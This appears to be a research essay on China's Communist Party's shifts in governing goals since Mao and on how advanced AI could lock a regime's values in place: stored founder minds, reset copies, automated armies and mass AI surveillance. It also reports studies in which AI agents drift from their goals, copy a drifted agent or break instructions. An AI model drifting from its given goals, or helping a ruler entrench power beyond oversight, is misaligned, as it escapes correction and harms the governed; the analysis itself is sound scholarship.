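Caplan's explanation combines succession with the existence of freer countries alongside totalitarian ones. He thinks new leaders often moderated because people in the freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to see this firsthand, and they lost faith in their own system. A government could avoid that loss of faith by isolating its country, as Albania did, but it would then stop learning from others and might fall dangerously far behind.

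In May 1978 Gu Mu, a vice-premier, took a group of officials to France, Switzerland, Belgium, Denmark and West Germany. They reported that one West German open-cast mine produced 50 million tonnes of coal a year with 2,000 workers, and that China would have needed 160,000 to produce the same amount. Gu reported to the leadership in June, at a meeting that lasted into the night, and also told them that European governments and companies were keen to lend and sell to China. In October Deng visited Japan, where he rode a bullet train and toured a Nissan factory.

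Guangdong's leaders could make the same comparison at their own border. People were fleeing the province for Hong Kong in large numbers, and farmers on the Hong Kong side earned many times what Guangdong's farmers did. In 1979 Xi Zhongxun, who was then in charge of Guangdong and was the father of Xi Jinping, asked Beijing to let the province trade and attract investment more freely, and the first special economic zones followed.

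The comparison clearly changed what the party's leaders thought was possible. But Liu and Deng had wanted development in 1956, when the model was the Soviet Union, and Deng had pressed for it again in 1975, so the tours can't explain that goal. They are a much better explanation for why China sought foreign loans, technology and investors after decades of stressing self-reliance.

Comparison with other countries doesn't always encourage reform either. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, conservatives in Beijing blamed Gorbachev's political changes and saw market reform as a step toward the same outcome. Deng concluded that a communist party would lose public support if it failed to raise living standards. The party eventually accepted both lessons, expanding markets while allowing no political competition.

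### Village experiments and new social groups

The best-known local experiment took place in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui. Beijing Review reports that the collective's income provided each person with an average of only 25.8 yuan a year. Yan Hongchang, who had left to do odd jobs elsewhere, came back after Mao's allies fell from power. At the end of 1978 he became deputy leader of the production team by promising to find a way to feed everyone. The villagers were unwilling to share quotas even in small groups, so he and the team leader tried giving each household its own. The families agreed to keep this secret and, if the authorities jailed the two leaders, to raise their children. Official accounts say that grain output more than tripled the next year, though drought had made the 1978 harvest unusually small.

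The Xiaogang story shows what desperate farmers were willing to risk, but it can't explain the party's change of goal, because the leaders in Beijing were settling on modernisation in the same weeks and knew nothing about the village. Xiaogang gave them a method. Even the method needed political protection, which came from Wan Li, Anhui's party secretary, who was an ally of Deng and had himself been a victim of the Cultural Revolution. At the start of 1978 the vice-premier Ji Dengkui was in charge of agriculture (China Daily, 2016), and Wan took over in 1980. Farmers in many other villages later told researchers that officials had ordered them to divide the land.

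The leaders also had to stop regarding the method as a betrayal of socialism. Meng (2025) explains in *Demystifying the complexity of institutional change* that Mao saw farming by production teams as the socialist road and farming by families as the capitalist one. Deng questioned that distinction. Without someone in authority willing to question it, leaders could treat a good harvest as evidence of capitalism's appeal.

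In *Mao's Invisible Hand* (2011), the political scientists Sebastian Heilmann and Elizabeth Perry trace this way of making policy, much as Saich does, to the party's years of guerrilla war. Central leaders let some places try something, watch the results and extend what works. The party has used the method for land reform, special economic zones, bankruptcy law and much else, and it helps to explain how a dictatorship could keep learning. But the party has never let a county try government by a rival party, and in Heilmann's account the centre keeps control over the aims while localities mostly find ways to achieve them.

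Private entrepreneurs barely existed in 1978, so they can't have caused the turn to reform, though the party changed its doctrine to admit them after they had grown rich. Two other groups mattered earlier. Deng needed scientists and engineers, and in March 1978 he declared that intellectuals belonged to the working class. Millions of young people whom Mao had sent to the countryside were also returning jobless to the cities, and the party allowed small businesses partly to give them work. In each case, the leadership raised the official status of people who could help it solve a problem.

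### Reversals under living leaders

If the party could change only when a leader died, its leaders would never reverse themselves. They have done so several times.

Mao had called the United States the chief enemy of the world's peoples, but in February 1972 he received President Nixon in Beijing. He wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union, which was massing troops on China's northern border. The visit also made it possible to buy more Western machinery and prepared the way for the tours of 1978. Although this was a dramatic change in foreign policy, Mao's aims for China stayed the same, and he went on defending the Cultural Revolution at home.

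Deng was 87 when he revived the market reforms with his southern tour of 1992. Jiang Zemin, the general secretary, had gone along with the conservatives, and the national press at first said little about the tour. Deng warned that anyone who opposed reform should leave office. Senior military officers supported him, and within months Jiang did too. An old leader had pushed a younger one into faster change, the reverse of what we would expect if change came from younger leaders replacing older ones. Still, both men already wanted growth. They disagreed about how much of the economy they could safely leave to the market.

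The end of zero-Covid was the most sudden reversal. For almost three years the government had tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. Xi defended the policy at the party congress in October 2022. By then the Omicron variant was spreading faster than officials could trace it, local governments were running short of money and the economy was suffering. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people. Many people believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the rescue, though officials denied it. Crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, often holding up blank sheets of paper, and a few people in Shanghai called for Xi to step down.

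On 7 December the government dropped most of the controls, with little preparation for the wave of infections that followed. It reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over the next five weeks, while outside estimates of deaths for the whole wave mostly range from one to two million. In February 2023 the leadership announced a "decisive victory" without admitting that the policy had gone on too long.

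We can't tell how much the protests contributed, since the virus was already escaping control and officials had begun to relax some rules in November. But the episode shows that even a leader as dominant as Xi can take only weeks to abandon a policy closely tied to his name. It reveals almost nothing about his deeper aims, because a government that wanted growth, order and its own survival had reason both to impose the controls in 2020 and to drop them in 2022.

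None of these three reversals changed the governing goal, but the party's return to class struggle between 1957 and 1962 did. Mao moved the party away from the line of 1956 while he and everyone else who had adopted it were alive. So the goal could change without a leader's death, provided that the leader himself wanted the change.

### What the turn of 1978 needed

The changes almost certainly required Mao's removal from power. He had stopped the retreat from collective farming in 1962 and Deng's programme in 1975, and he showed no sign of changing his mind in 1976. If he had lived in good health for another ten years, the party would probably have stayed officially committed to class struggle into the mid-1980s, even if he had allowed many practical exceptions.

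Mao's death was not enough on its own. If his radical allies had won the succession struggle, they would have tried to continue the Cultural Revolution, so the change also required leaders who wanted something different and had the standing to take over. Deng was the most effective of these leaders, but perhaps not indispensable. The failure of the Cultural Revolution was nearly as important, because it turned a minority view of the 1960s into one that most surviving senior officials could support. It is hard to imagine such a quick change without that failure.

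Comparisons with foreign countries and village experiments helped but were not necessary. Without the tours and Xiaogang, the party would probably still have put modernisation first, but it would have opened to foreign business more slowly and kept collective farming for longer. China might then have looked more like the Soviet Union of the 1970s. That would have left hundreds of millions of people much worse off, even with the same official goal.

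The leader had to lose the power to veto a change, but he didn't have to die, although with Mao nobody could find another way. Soviet leaders removed Khrushchev in 1964 and let him live out his retirement. Deng and his allies eased Hua out of the chairmanship in 1981. Hua remained on the Central Committee until 2002, and the party has never gone back to the goal he inherited.

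## How could advanced AI stop the party's values from changing?

China could turn to reform in 1978 only because Mao had died and could no longer veto it, and because people who disagreed with him had taken over. Advanced AI could in principle prevent both. It might keep a ruler alive or enforce his wishes after his death, and it might keep officials with other ideas away from power.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how advanced AI could keep its owner's values from changing. The AI would have to reliably keep to whatever goal its makers gave it. Its owner would have to be safe from interruption, either by dominating the world or by holding a share of power that nobody else could take away. The owner would also have to want its values fixed. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

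### Storing a set of values

Past rulers could leave behind only memories and writing, which tell us very little about what they would have thought about a new situation. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by modern technology. Mao's heirs took advantage of this in 1981, when they redefined Mao Zedong Thought after his death.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime might copy a human brain into software, or build an AI to represent its founders. The AI could discuss unusual cases with the founders at length, until it could predict their views on questions they had never considered. Either kind of stored mind could then object to changes in the party's values.

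An advanced AI could represent almost any goal, from banning certain weapons to doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. The Chinese Communist Party's monopoly on power would probably be its easiest goal to specify, because it resembles a ban and most violations are obvious. "A rich and strong China" would need far more interpretation. For instance, the AI would have to decide whether a smaller but richer population made the country stronger.

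Computers can preserve such a record almost perfectly. The simplest method is to keep several copies of every digit and go by the majority. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two out of three are wrong is about three in a million, and this chance falls exponentially as more copies are added. The machine can protect its calculations similarly by running each step on several processors and passing on the most common answer. The extra hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even an enormously long calculation remains practical.

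This method assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor strike on a data centre would destroy every copy there at once. The owner would therefore keep copies around the world and replace any that were lost. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then erase the record.

### Machines that carry out the values

A perfect record has no effect unless somebody acts on it, and Xi has found that human officials have desires of their own. Finnveden and colleagues describe an arrangement in which AI systems would do all the work the institution needed to survive, including commanding its troops, gathering information and producing its energy.

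Those systems would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change their goals. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits and intuitions, so new experiences can change those values, and the same may be true of AI. The concepts in a goal can also lose their meaning. A system told to serve the working class would have to decide what that meant once machines did all the work.

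The main remedy for drifting values is to consult the original stored mind. When a hard case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy and tell it only what it needed to know. To stop the briefing from determining the answer, the institution could start many copies, give them the facts in different orders and let them argue. It would often reset machines doing routine work to a tested state. Machines that had to learn for longer would work under supervisors that had learned less, so the supervisors' values would have had less chance to drift.

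MacAskill compares this to a US Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the Constitution means. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse mention a simpler version, in which a regime saves a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

Any such system has to distinguish a change of values from a sensible response to new facts. The party's history shows how hard that is, since in 1981 its leaders said they had only corrected Mao's mistake about a hostile class. Finnveden and colleagues propose a test in which the original mind gets an accurate summary of what the more experienced mind now wants. If the original is confident that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the experienced mind's values have drifted.

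If the party had used an AI to preserve its values, the result would have depended heavily on the year it chose. An AI made in 1966 to represent Mao would surely have rejected the China of 1992, which had private employers and a stock exchange in Shanghai. One made in 1956 to represent the party's Eighth Congress would have rejected the Cultural Revolution.

### Would the machines drift anyway?

Researchers already measure "goal drift" in AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In the first, the goal drops out of the text the agent is working from. In the second, the goal is still in the text, but the agent loses track of what the goal refers to.

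*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested AI agents that were told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent models mostly kept to the goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often copied its behaviour instead of correcting it.

For a regime that wants fixed values, this result is partly encouraging. The drift came from what the agents had read, so a fresh copy that had not read it should be unaffected. But a supervisor has to read some of the work it checks, and might pick up the drift that way. Finnveden and colleagues foresaw that the material could corrupt the systems testing it, and suggested that a few unaffected testers could report the problem and have the rest reset. That would work if the material affected only some of the testers. But identical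 copies may all fail in the same way, and a majority vote among them can't correct an error they share.

One proposed way to prevent errors that all the AI systems share is to keep the systems away from whatever causes them. An institution that feared changes in its values enough could forbid philosophical inquiry or even halt technological progress. The party already has some experience restricting inquiry, as Document No. 9 shows. But it also wants China to lead the world in technology, so halting progress would conflict with that goal unless it had no rivals left.

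*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that agents writing software broke some of their instructions much more readily than others. Three factors appeared to matter: how well an instruction fitted the model's own values, adversarial pressure, and how much material the agent had accumulated. If that holds for more advanced systems, a regime would have the most trouble with orders that conflicted with what its models had learned in training. But these were short tests on today's agents, so they are weak evidence about machines that might learn for centuries.

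### Nobody can yet build the reliable version

The plan also assumes that developers can give an AI the intended goal to begin with, which they can't yet do reliably. This difficulty is known as the alignment problem. In the experiments published in 2026, agents still broke some of their instructions or copied another agent's drift away from its goal.

Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution would find it easier to align AI with its values. It could make do with AI of roughly human ability, and it could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check. It could also accept AI whose values were only close to its own, if the alternative was to hand power to generations of people whose values might drift further. But most of these advantages come only after an institution is dominant. A party still racing the United States would have to make its AI both reliable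 and competitive.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a government can't frighten a machine into obedience or win its affection. Machines do differ from human subjects in this way, but a regime that could choose their goals would need neither fear nor affection. The argument therefore depends on the paper's further claim that AI systems will develop in "unalignable" ways.

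If that claim is right, the party probably won't go back to changing its mind every few decades. Finnveden and colleagues think that deploying AGI widely without solving alignment would likely lead to misaligned AI systems ruling the world. The party would then lose its monopoly on power, and no other group of people could expect to govern either.

They consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption "solid", but they are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability but can't show that they have identified every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely. Leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they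 would put at least a 20 per cent probability on this being feasible.

### Rulers who don't die and successors made to order

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds several ways to preserve values that rely less on a stored constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If AI sped up medical research enough to stop ageing, a ruler might also survive in his own body.

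At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, a microphone caught Xi telling Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un that people could soon live to 150, according to Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025). A casual remark isn't evidence of a plan, although MyJoyOnline notes that neither Xi nor Putin has expressed any intention of stepping down.

Living longer wouldn't by itself keep a ruler's values the same, because people change their values during their lives, as the economist Robin Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill. Mao, for example, went along with the Eighth Congress in 1956 and turned against its main conclusion a year later. An immortal Mao could have kept Deng out of power forever, but he might have invented several more programmes of his own. Immortality therefore leads much more directly to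 regime lock-in than to value lock-in.

Self-modification could stop the party's values from changing. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, which would be easiest for minds that run on computers. A believer could make himself incapable of doubt, and a political extremist might do so to prove his loyalty. Ordinary people might then face social pressure to do the same. Such pressure is easy to imagine in the Chinese party, where officials already have to declare their loyalty in public. The change would also tend to last, because someone who has made himself want to keep obeying a leader has no reason to reverse it.

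A regime could also design its successors. MacAskill thinks that most minds created after AGI will probably be artificial, with preferences chosen by their makers, and that parents may one day choose their children's preferences. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on subjects who were designed to support him, and MacAskill expects that a future dictator's subjects would more likely be like this than secretly oppose him.

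An artificial successor would solve Xi's problem of finding out what a possible heir really wants. He could run thousands of copies through simulated crises without telling them whether the crises were real, and perhaps read their intentions directly. But he would have no such power over the roughly 100 million existing party members, so he would have to replace them, wait for them to die or persuade them to alter themselves.

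### What would happen to the old causes of change?

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have made governments unstable: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. They don't claim the list is complete. The party's history includes examples of all four, though AI would remove some more easily than others.

Foreign intervention includes influence as well as invasion. Soviet troops on the border helped push Mao towards Nixon, and seeing West German mines and Hong Kong wages encouraged his successors to open the economy. If the party dominated the world, there would be no outsiders to threaten it or look richer. MacAskill thinks borders could become permanent even without a dominant power, if defence became much easier than attack.

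But the officials who toured Europe in 1978 were impressed by how much richer it was than China, and strong military defences wouldn't stop officials from noticing such a difference. A party that held only a secure share of the world would also have to prevent such comparisons or make sure that it came out well in them. In the past, a country that isolated itself risked falling behind, as Caplan pointed out, but one with millions of AI researchers might not.

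Ageing and death did the most to change the party's values in 1976, when Mao died. Longer lives would delay the succession, but a ruler's goals could also outlast him. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who gives an AI control of the armed forces, surveillance and cyber weapons, and instructs it to keep pursuing his goals after he dies. This would work only if the AI obeyed the dead leader over his living colleagues, who would have strong reasons to reprogram it first.

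Titotal objected that AI would reshape the party's values by bringing technological and social change. Finnveden and colleagues accept that inventions have changed values before. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. In China, the need for growth gave the party reason to honour engineers and later to admit business owners, two groups it had once treated as suspect.

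They reply that new technology changes who rules only when the contenders are fairly evenly matched. If one group already controlled unlimited numbers of loyal machines, an invention would be unlikely to help a weak group with different values overtake it. An AI could also be equally good at engineering regardless of its final goal, so the party could have engineers without accommodating their opinions. Eventually there might be no major technologies left to invent.

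This seems right about a party that already dominates, but it is a much weaker answer for the period before that. MacAskill expects AGI to bring many of these technologies within years or decades, so the party would have to get through more upheaval than it has seen since 1949 before reaching stability. So titotal could be right about the transition but wrong about what comes after it.

Internal rebellion is possible largely because regimes depend on people who can refuse orders. Hua Guofeng needed the leadership's own guard unit to arrest Mao's radical allies in 1976, and in 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing. Soldiers and police could not make such choices if loyal machines did their jobs. Anyone else who rebelled would have to defeat a state that no longer needed their work and could watch them constantly.

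Using AI to watch everyone constantly would be expensive at first. Finnveden and colleagues imagine assigning one AI to each person, and estimate that renting computing power at least roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 1.4 billion people around the clock would have cost over $120 trillion a year, more than the whole world produced. But computing has historically become between six and 300 times cheaper every decade. The researchers also doubt that a dominant regime would need to watch everybody so closely, since it would mainly be concerned with stopping people from building rival armies or weapons of mass destruction.

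The party would have to keep the most powerful systems to itself. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AGI could push societies towards a despotic state, but could also weaken states if its capabilities spread quickly to private groups. Cyber attacks are another risk to the party's control. Finnveden and colleagues call them their main uncertainty here, because a single hack could do more damage where one organisation runs everything.

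Their list leaves out learning from disasters, which mattered a great deal in changing Chinese officials' views. AI might remove this cause too, since MacAskill expects better forecasting to prevent many of the mistakes that have cost leaders their influence. Accurate harvest figures in 1959 might have saved millions of lives, but they would also have spared Mao the failure that discredited his methods. Forecasting would have been less likely to prevent the Cultural Revolution, because Mao largely got the upheaval he wanted. The officials who lived through it hated the result, and a regime could prevent that kind of lesson only if its officials were incapable of learning from what they experienced.

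### Hanson on decay and dominance

Hanson doubts that any of this would last. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change. Software can be copied forever, but its values often change too, and it "consistently rots".

Hanson describes the process in *Will World Government Rot?* As programmers adapt a large software system to new needs, separate parts come to depend on each other. Each further change then takes more work, until it becomes easier to write a new system. Hanson sees something similar in legal codes, in firms that grow more slowly with age and in empires that rise and fall. Competitors normally replace the decayed ones, but a world government would have no competitors.

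This is a good reason to doubt that a locked-in regime would govern well, but a weaker reason to expect its values to change. Software decays mostly because people keep altering it, and a regime could leave the stored original alone and rebuild the systems around it whenever they became unworkable. The human organisations on Hanson's list also had no way of consulting their founders. In *What Makes Stuff Rot?* he allows that global structures may last a very long time, despite serious decay, if they effectively repress dissent. A party that governed a little worse every century while pursuing the same aims would still be locked in. Decay is much more dangerous for a party with capable rivals abroad, who could exploit it.

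Hanson also doubts that anyone would gain the necessary dominance. He thinks this might happen only if a single AI quickly became more capable than all of humanity combined, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill's later essay relies less on a sudden takeover. He argues that a country could first entrench its constitution at home, and that the constitution could last indefinitely if the country later came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of power. China could therefore begin the process without having defeated anyone, though it would still be exposed to richer and freer neighbours meanwhile.

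Even with reliable machines and a secure position, the leaders would have to want their values fixed. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may choose to build an institution whose goal its own founders couldn't later change. MacAskill thinks that people who have secured power for a while will usually want to keep it a little longer, since power helps with nearly any aim. Party leaders therefore have a strong reason to protect their monopoly, but much less reason to make a growth strategy or a theory of class permanent, because they have often found it useful to revise those.

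## Whose orders would the machines follow?

A leader who wanted to make the party's monopoly permanent but keep everything else open to revision would have to build that distinction into his machines. When a ruler dies or his colleagues fall out, human soldiers decide for themselves whom to obey. With an automated army, someone would have to decide this in advance, and what became permanent would depend on that decision.

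Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists goals that AI could preserve, including reverence for a particular religion, which is a fixed value, and democratic decision-making, which fixes only a procedure. An AI could also follow the wishes of certain people, so for China it matters a great deal who could still change the party's course.

### Three kinds of loyalty

| The machines obey | Who can change the governing goal | If the ruler dies | If the ruler changes his mind |
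|---|---|---|---|
| A person | He alone, by giving an order | Control passes to an heir he has named or to a stored imitation of him; without either, nobody has it | The state follows him at once |
| The party's formal procedures | Anyone who can win a vote in the right body | The party elects a successor, whom the machines then obey | He has to win the vote |
| A fixed text | Nobody, where the text is clear, unless it allows amendment | The goal stays the same | The machines stop him from acting on it |

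Machines loyal to one man would keep him in power, but his goals could change whenever his opinions did. Machines loyal to Mao would have enforced both his decision to bring Deng Xiaoping back and his later decision to dismiss Deng again.

Loyalty to procedures would allow more change. If a party congress voted to let other parties compete for power, the machines would have to accept even that. But obeying the party's rules is different from obeying whoever holds office under them. If the machines always followed the general secretary's orders, he could order them to stop the next congress from meeting. To prevent this, the machines would have to enforce the rules against him too.

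A text can limit everyone, including the people who wrote it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines military and police AIs that obey a constitution, watch for attempts to build machines that don't, and refer disputes to an AI whose goal is to uphold it. This could be awkward for the party, whose 1969 constitution named the defence minister, Lin Biao, as Mao's successor. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing China, and the party accused him of plotting to kill Mao. If he had stayed, machines bound to the 1969 text would have had to treat him as the heir, whatever Mao thought of him. An amendment clause would have solved the problem, but it would have given the real power to whoever could pass amendments.

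### The arrests of October 1976

When Mao died on 9 September 1976, four of his radical allies sat on the Politburo: his widow Jiang Qing, Zhang Chunqiao, Yao Wenyuan and Wang Hongwen. The party later called them the Gang of Four. Zhang and Wang were two of the four remaining members of the Politburo Standing Committee. The other two were Hua Guofeng and Ye Jianying, the informal leader of the army's old commanders. Hua was premier and the party's first vice-chairman, so he was now its most senior official.

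*Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022) reconstructs what happened next from memoirs, internal speeches and provincial archives. Ye seems at first to have planned to wait until after Mao's funeral, then have a Politburo meeting criticise and demote the four. His side could count on at least six votes against their four. But the four could then have appealed to the Central Committee. Ye and the veteran planner Chen Yun went through its membership and weren't sure they would win there.

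They also had a Soviet precedent in mind. In 1957 most of the Soviet leadership tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev. His defence minister used military planes to bring Central Committee members to Moscow, where they overruled the leadership. When a colleague of Hua's suggested settling the matter at a meeting, Li Xiannian, another plotter, asked him whether he knew how Khrushchev had come to power.

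Hua decided to use force. Wang Dongxing, a Politburo member who commanded the leaders' guards, planned the operation. On the evening of 6 October, according to the 8964 Museum, Hua, Ye and Wang Dongxing waited in a room while Zhang, Wang Hongwen and Yao arrived separately. They read each man the decision against him, and the guards took him away. Another team went to Jiang's home. She wrote to Hua that her captors claimed to be acting on his orders, adding, "I don't know whether this is a decision of the Central Committee."

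The Politburo had not taken a full vote before the arrests. Its members in Beijing met later that night, when Ye explained them and proposed that Hua become party chairman. The Central Committee did not approve the purge until nine months later.

The army took no part in the arrests, but Torigian thinks Hua would almost certainly not have dared to order them without its support. The day before the arrests, Ye told a senior general to stay by the telephone and keep control of the army, navy and air force. Soldiers then helped occupy the radio and television stations and the offices of the *People's Daily*. In Shanghai, where the four had armed a militia, some of their supporters wanted to fight. They gave up within about a week because, as one of them put it, the militia could not resist the army.

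The official case against the four was weak. The plotters said the four had been preparing a coup. Torigian rejects this claim, though he allows that Hua and the others may have believed it. The plotters also quoted Mao's criticisms of the four, but Mao had said the problem was not a big one and could wait for years if necessary. Chien Liu, in *Smashing the Gang of Four Revisited*, uses the plotters' own memoirs to argue that Hua's side usurped power. That seems right under the party's rules, none of which let a vice-chairman lock up fellow members of the Standing Committee.

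Hua's rank still mattered. Ye told him that the arrests would have been difficult if Hua, who ran the party's daily affairs, had not approved them. Torigian describes such contests as a "knife fight with weird rules", in which prestige and control of armed men count for more than formal votes. Shih, in a review of *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, thinks that this underrates the rules, because only a handful of people at the top could compete at all, and generals with hundreds of thousands of troops never tried to take the top position. Shih also asks, and nobody has fully explained, why the four could not defend themselves better when General Ding Sheng, commander of the Nanjing military region, was on good terms with at least two of them.

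### How Deng displaced Hua

Hua now led the party, the government and the military commission, while Deng was under house arrest and had no post. Hua told the Politburo in January 1977 that Deng's return to work was a matter of time, and the Central Committee restored him that July. On 1 August, at a celebration of the army's founding, a giant portrait of Deng appeared on the stage and the whole crowd stood to applaud. The party leadership issued a notice calling this a serious political incident, and staff officers mocked it. Hua was their commander-in-chief, but Deng had helped lead some of the largest campaigns of the civil war.

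Torigian finds no real policy difference between Hua and Deng. He stresses status and old grievances in explaining what followed, which older accounts treat as a reformer's victory over a Maoist. Hua had risen during the Cultural Revolution while older officials were in disgrace. At a party conference in November 1978, he meant to discuss farming, the economy and the change in the party's main task. But the Standing Committee lost control of the agenda when the older officials raised old cases of persecution and attacked Wang Dongxing, whose investigators still held files on them.

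In October 1979 Hua left for a four-week tour of western Europe. While he was away, Deng and the old marshals pressed ahead with plans to replace senior military commanders. Party historians say Deng also used the time to lobby against Hua, though they disagree about how many people he approached. Wang Dongxing and other allies of Hua lost their positions in February 1980. Hua gave up the premiership that September. In June 1981 he lost the party chairmanship to Hu Yaobang, who had opposed the change, and Deng took over the military commission.

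By Torigian's count, only two of the seven members of the new Standing Committee, Deng and Chen Yun, clearly had a low opinion of Hua. Hua was also popular lower in the party, and more than half of its 38 million members had joined during the Cultural Revolution. But he did not try to rally them. Two people whom Torigian considers highly credible told him that in June 1980 Ye asked Hua whether they should deal with Deng as they had dealt with the Gang of Four. Hua refused. He later said that another struggle inside the party would have hurt ordinary people.

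### The same years with automated guards

This thought experiment goes beyond what Torigian or the writers on AI claim. Suppose that by the time Mao died, reliable machines had replaced Wang Dongxing's guards, the army and the police, but the politicians and their aims were the same.

If the machines had been loyal to Mao, the outcome would have depended on what he had arranged for after his death. If he had told them to keep following his wishes, as judged by an AI imitation of him, they would probably have refused to arrest his widow. Mao had wanted old officials and people who had risen in the Cultural Revolution to rule together, so Hua would have had to keep chairing a leadership that included the Gang of Four. Deng could have returned only if the imitation had relented. That is possible, since Mao had recalled him once before, but it is much harder to believe that an imitation of the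 Mao of 1976 would have agreed to end class struggle two years later.

Mao could instead have left the machines to Hua. The arrests would then have been easy, because Hua would not have needed Wang Dongxing's cooperation or Ye's influence in the army. Hua could still have brought Deng back, as he did in reality, but the officers' applause for Deng would not have threatened him. Deng would probably have finished his career as Hua's deputy. The turn of 1978 would probably still have happened, since Hua also wanted modernisation, though he might have kept collective farming for longer.

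So even with AI fully in place and the regime more secure than ever, the party could have dropped Mao's goal within about two years of his death if control of the machines had passed to someone who wanted something else.

Machines loyal to the party's procedures would have refused Hua's order on 6 October. He would have had to call a meeting of the Politburo, where he would probably have won. The four could then have appealed to the Central Committee, and even Ye and Chen Yun could not tell who would have won there. If the four had won, the machines would have protected them, and Hua might have lost his position. Deng's return in 1977 would then have been very unlikely.

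If Hua had won, the Central Committee could have restored Deng as it did in reality, but Deng would have found it harder to displace Hua. The army's loyalty to Deng would no longer have mattered, and he would have had to beat a popular chairman in an honest vote. Formally, the Central Committee removed Hua in 1981, and the machines would have accepted its decision. But Hua had already given in by then, and we don't know whether Deng could have won if Hua had fought.

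The party's rules are also often vague. They did not make clear whether a conference could take over the Standing Committee's agenda, or whether the vice-chairmen of the military commission could plan new commands while the chairman was abroad. If nobody had settled such questions beforehand, the machines would have had to rule on them as a constitutional court does, but with the military force to impose their rulings.

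The party once produced a good candidate for a fixed text that machines could follow. In February 1977 an editorial promised to uphold whatever policy decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given, a rule critics called the "two whatevers". According to Torigian, its drafters wanted to calm people while the leadership prepared for Deng's return, although his return would break the rule. Deng complained that under this rule nobody could justify bringing him back. Hua soon stopped using it and criticised himself for it at the end of the 1978 conference. He later said that if he had really followed it, he would not have arrested the Gang of Four.

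If the machines had been following that rule since before Mao's death, they would probably have protected the Gang of Four, since Mao had never ordered their arrest. They would certainly have kept Deng out of power, and they would have stopped the party from abandoning class struggle. An apology from Hua for the rule would not have changed their behaviour, because it would not have been one of Mao's instructions. Machines that imitated Mao might at least have considered arguments for changing course.

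A text that protected only the party's monopoly would have made little difference. Hua, Deng and the Gang of Four all wanted the party to rule, so none of them would have violated the text, whether they chose class struggle or economic growth. A ban on rival parties also doesn't determine who should command the guards from day to day. The machines would still have had to obey a person or a procedure, and the governing goal would have depended on which one.

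AI that obeys whoever holds office entrenches the regime but lets that person decide the regime's values. If the AI instead obeys a text, it can also bind the rulers, but only on matters the text settles clearly.

It is also unclear what the four would have done if they had survived. The usual view is that they would have continued the Cultural Revolution, and Zhang did quarrel with Hua over importing a fertiliser plant. Torigian argues, however, that they had few policies of their own, mostly carried out what they thought Mao wanted, and accepted that economic growth was important. They had also tried to make peace with some officials Mao had purged. Without Mao or an imitation of him to follow, they might have become more moderate. A slower and more reluctant turn to modernisation seems at least as plausible as none, but much of the surviving evidence about them comes from people who helped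 to defeat them or gained from their fall.

### What would a general secretary choose?

The leader would probably prefer machines loyal to him personally, because they would keep him safe and leave him free to change his mind. But once the machines obeyed only him, nothing would protect the rest of the Politburo from arrest. His colleagues could foresee this, so they would have strong reason to stop him while the guards were still human. A leader who had already purged most of his potential opponents, as Xi Jinping has in the military commission, would face less risk of being stopped.

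A leader with perfectly obedient machines would still have to trust his heir. Mao chose Hua Guofeng, who arrested Mao's widow 27 days after Mao died. An heir who inherited such machines would be even freer than Hua was to ignore his predecessor's wishes.

The leader's colleagues would find loyalty to procedures easier to accept. It might also take little power from him at first, depending on which procedures he chose. The 1982 state constitution gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission overall responsibility for the commission's work, so an army that followed this rule would already take its orders from Xi. But others could use the rules to replace him. A general secretary can fill the Central Committee with his own people, but Khrushchev had promoted many of the people who removed him in 1964.

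A binding text seems the least attractive option for the leader, since he would have to obey it too. He might still accept one as part of a bargain. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who disagree could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, so that they wouldn't have to trust each other's promises. In 1976, the surviving leaders might have welcomed a rule that nobody could arrest a Politburo member without a vote. Ye said that the arrests of that October were the last time the party would use such a method, but if Torigian's sources are right, he proposed using it again less than four years later. Machines enforcing the rule could have blocked such an arrest.

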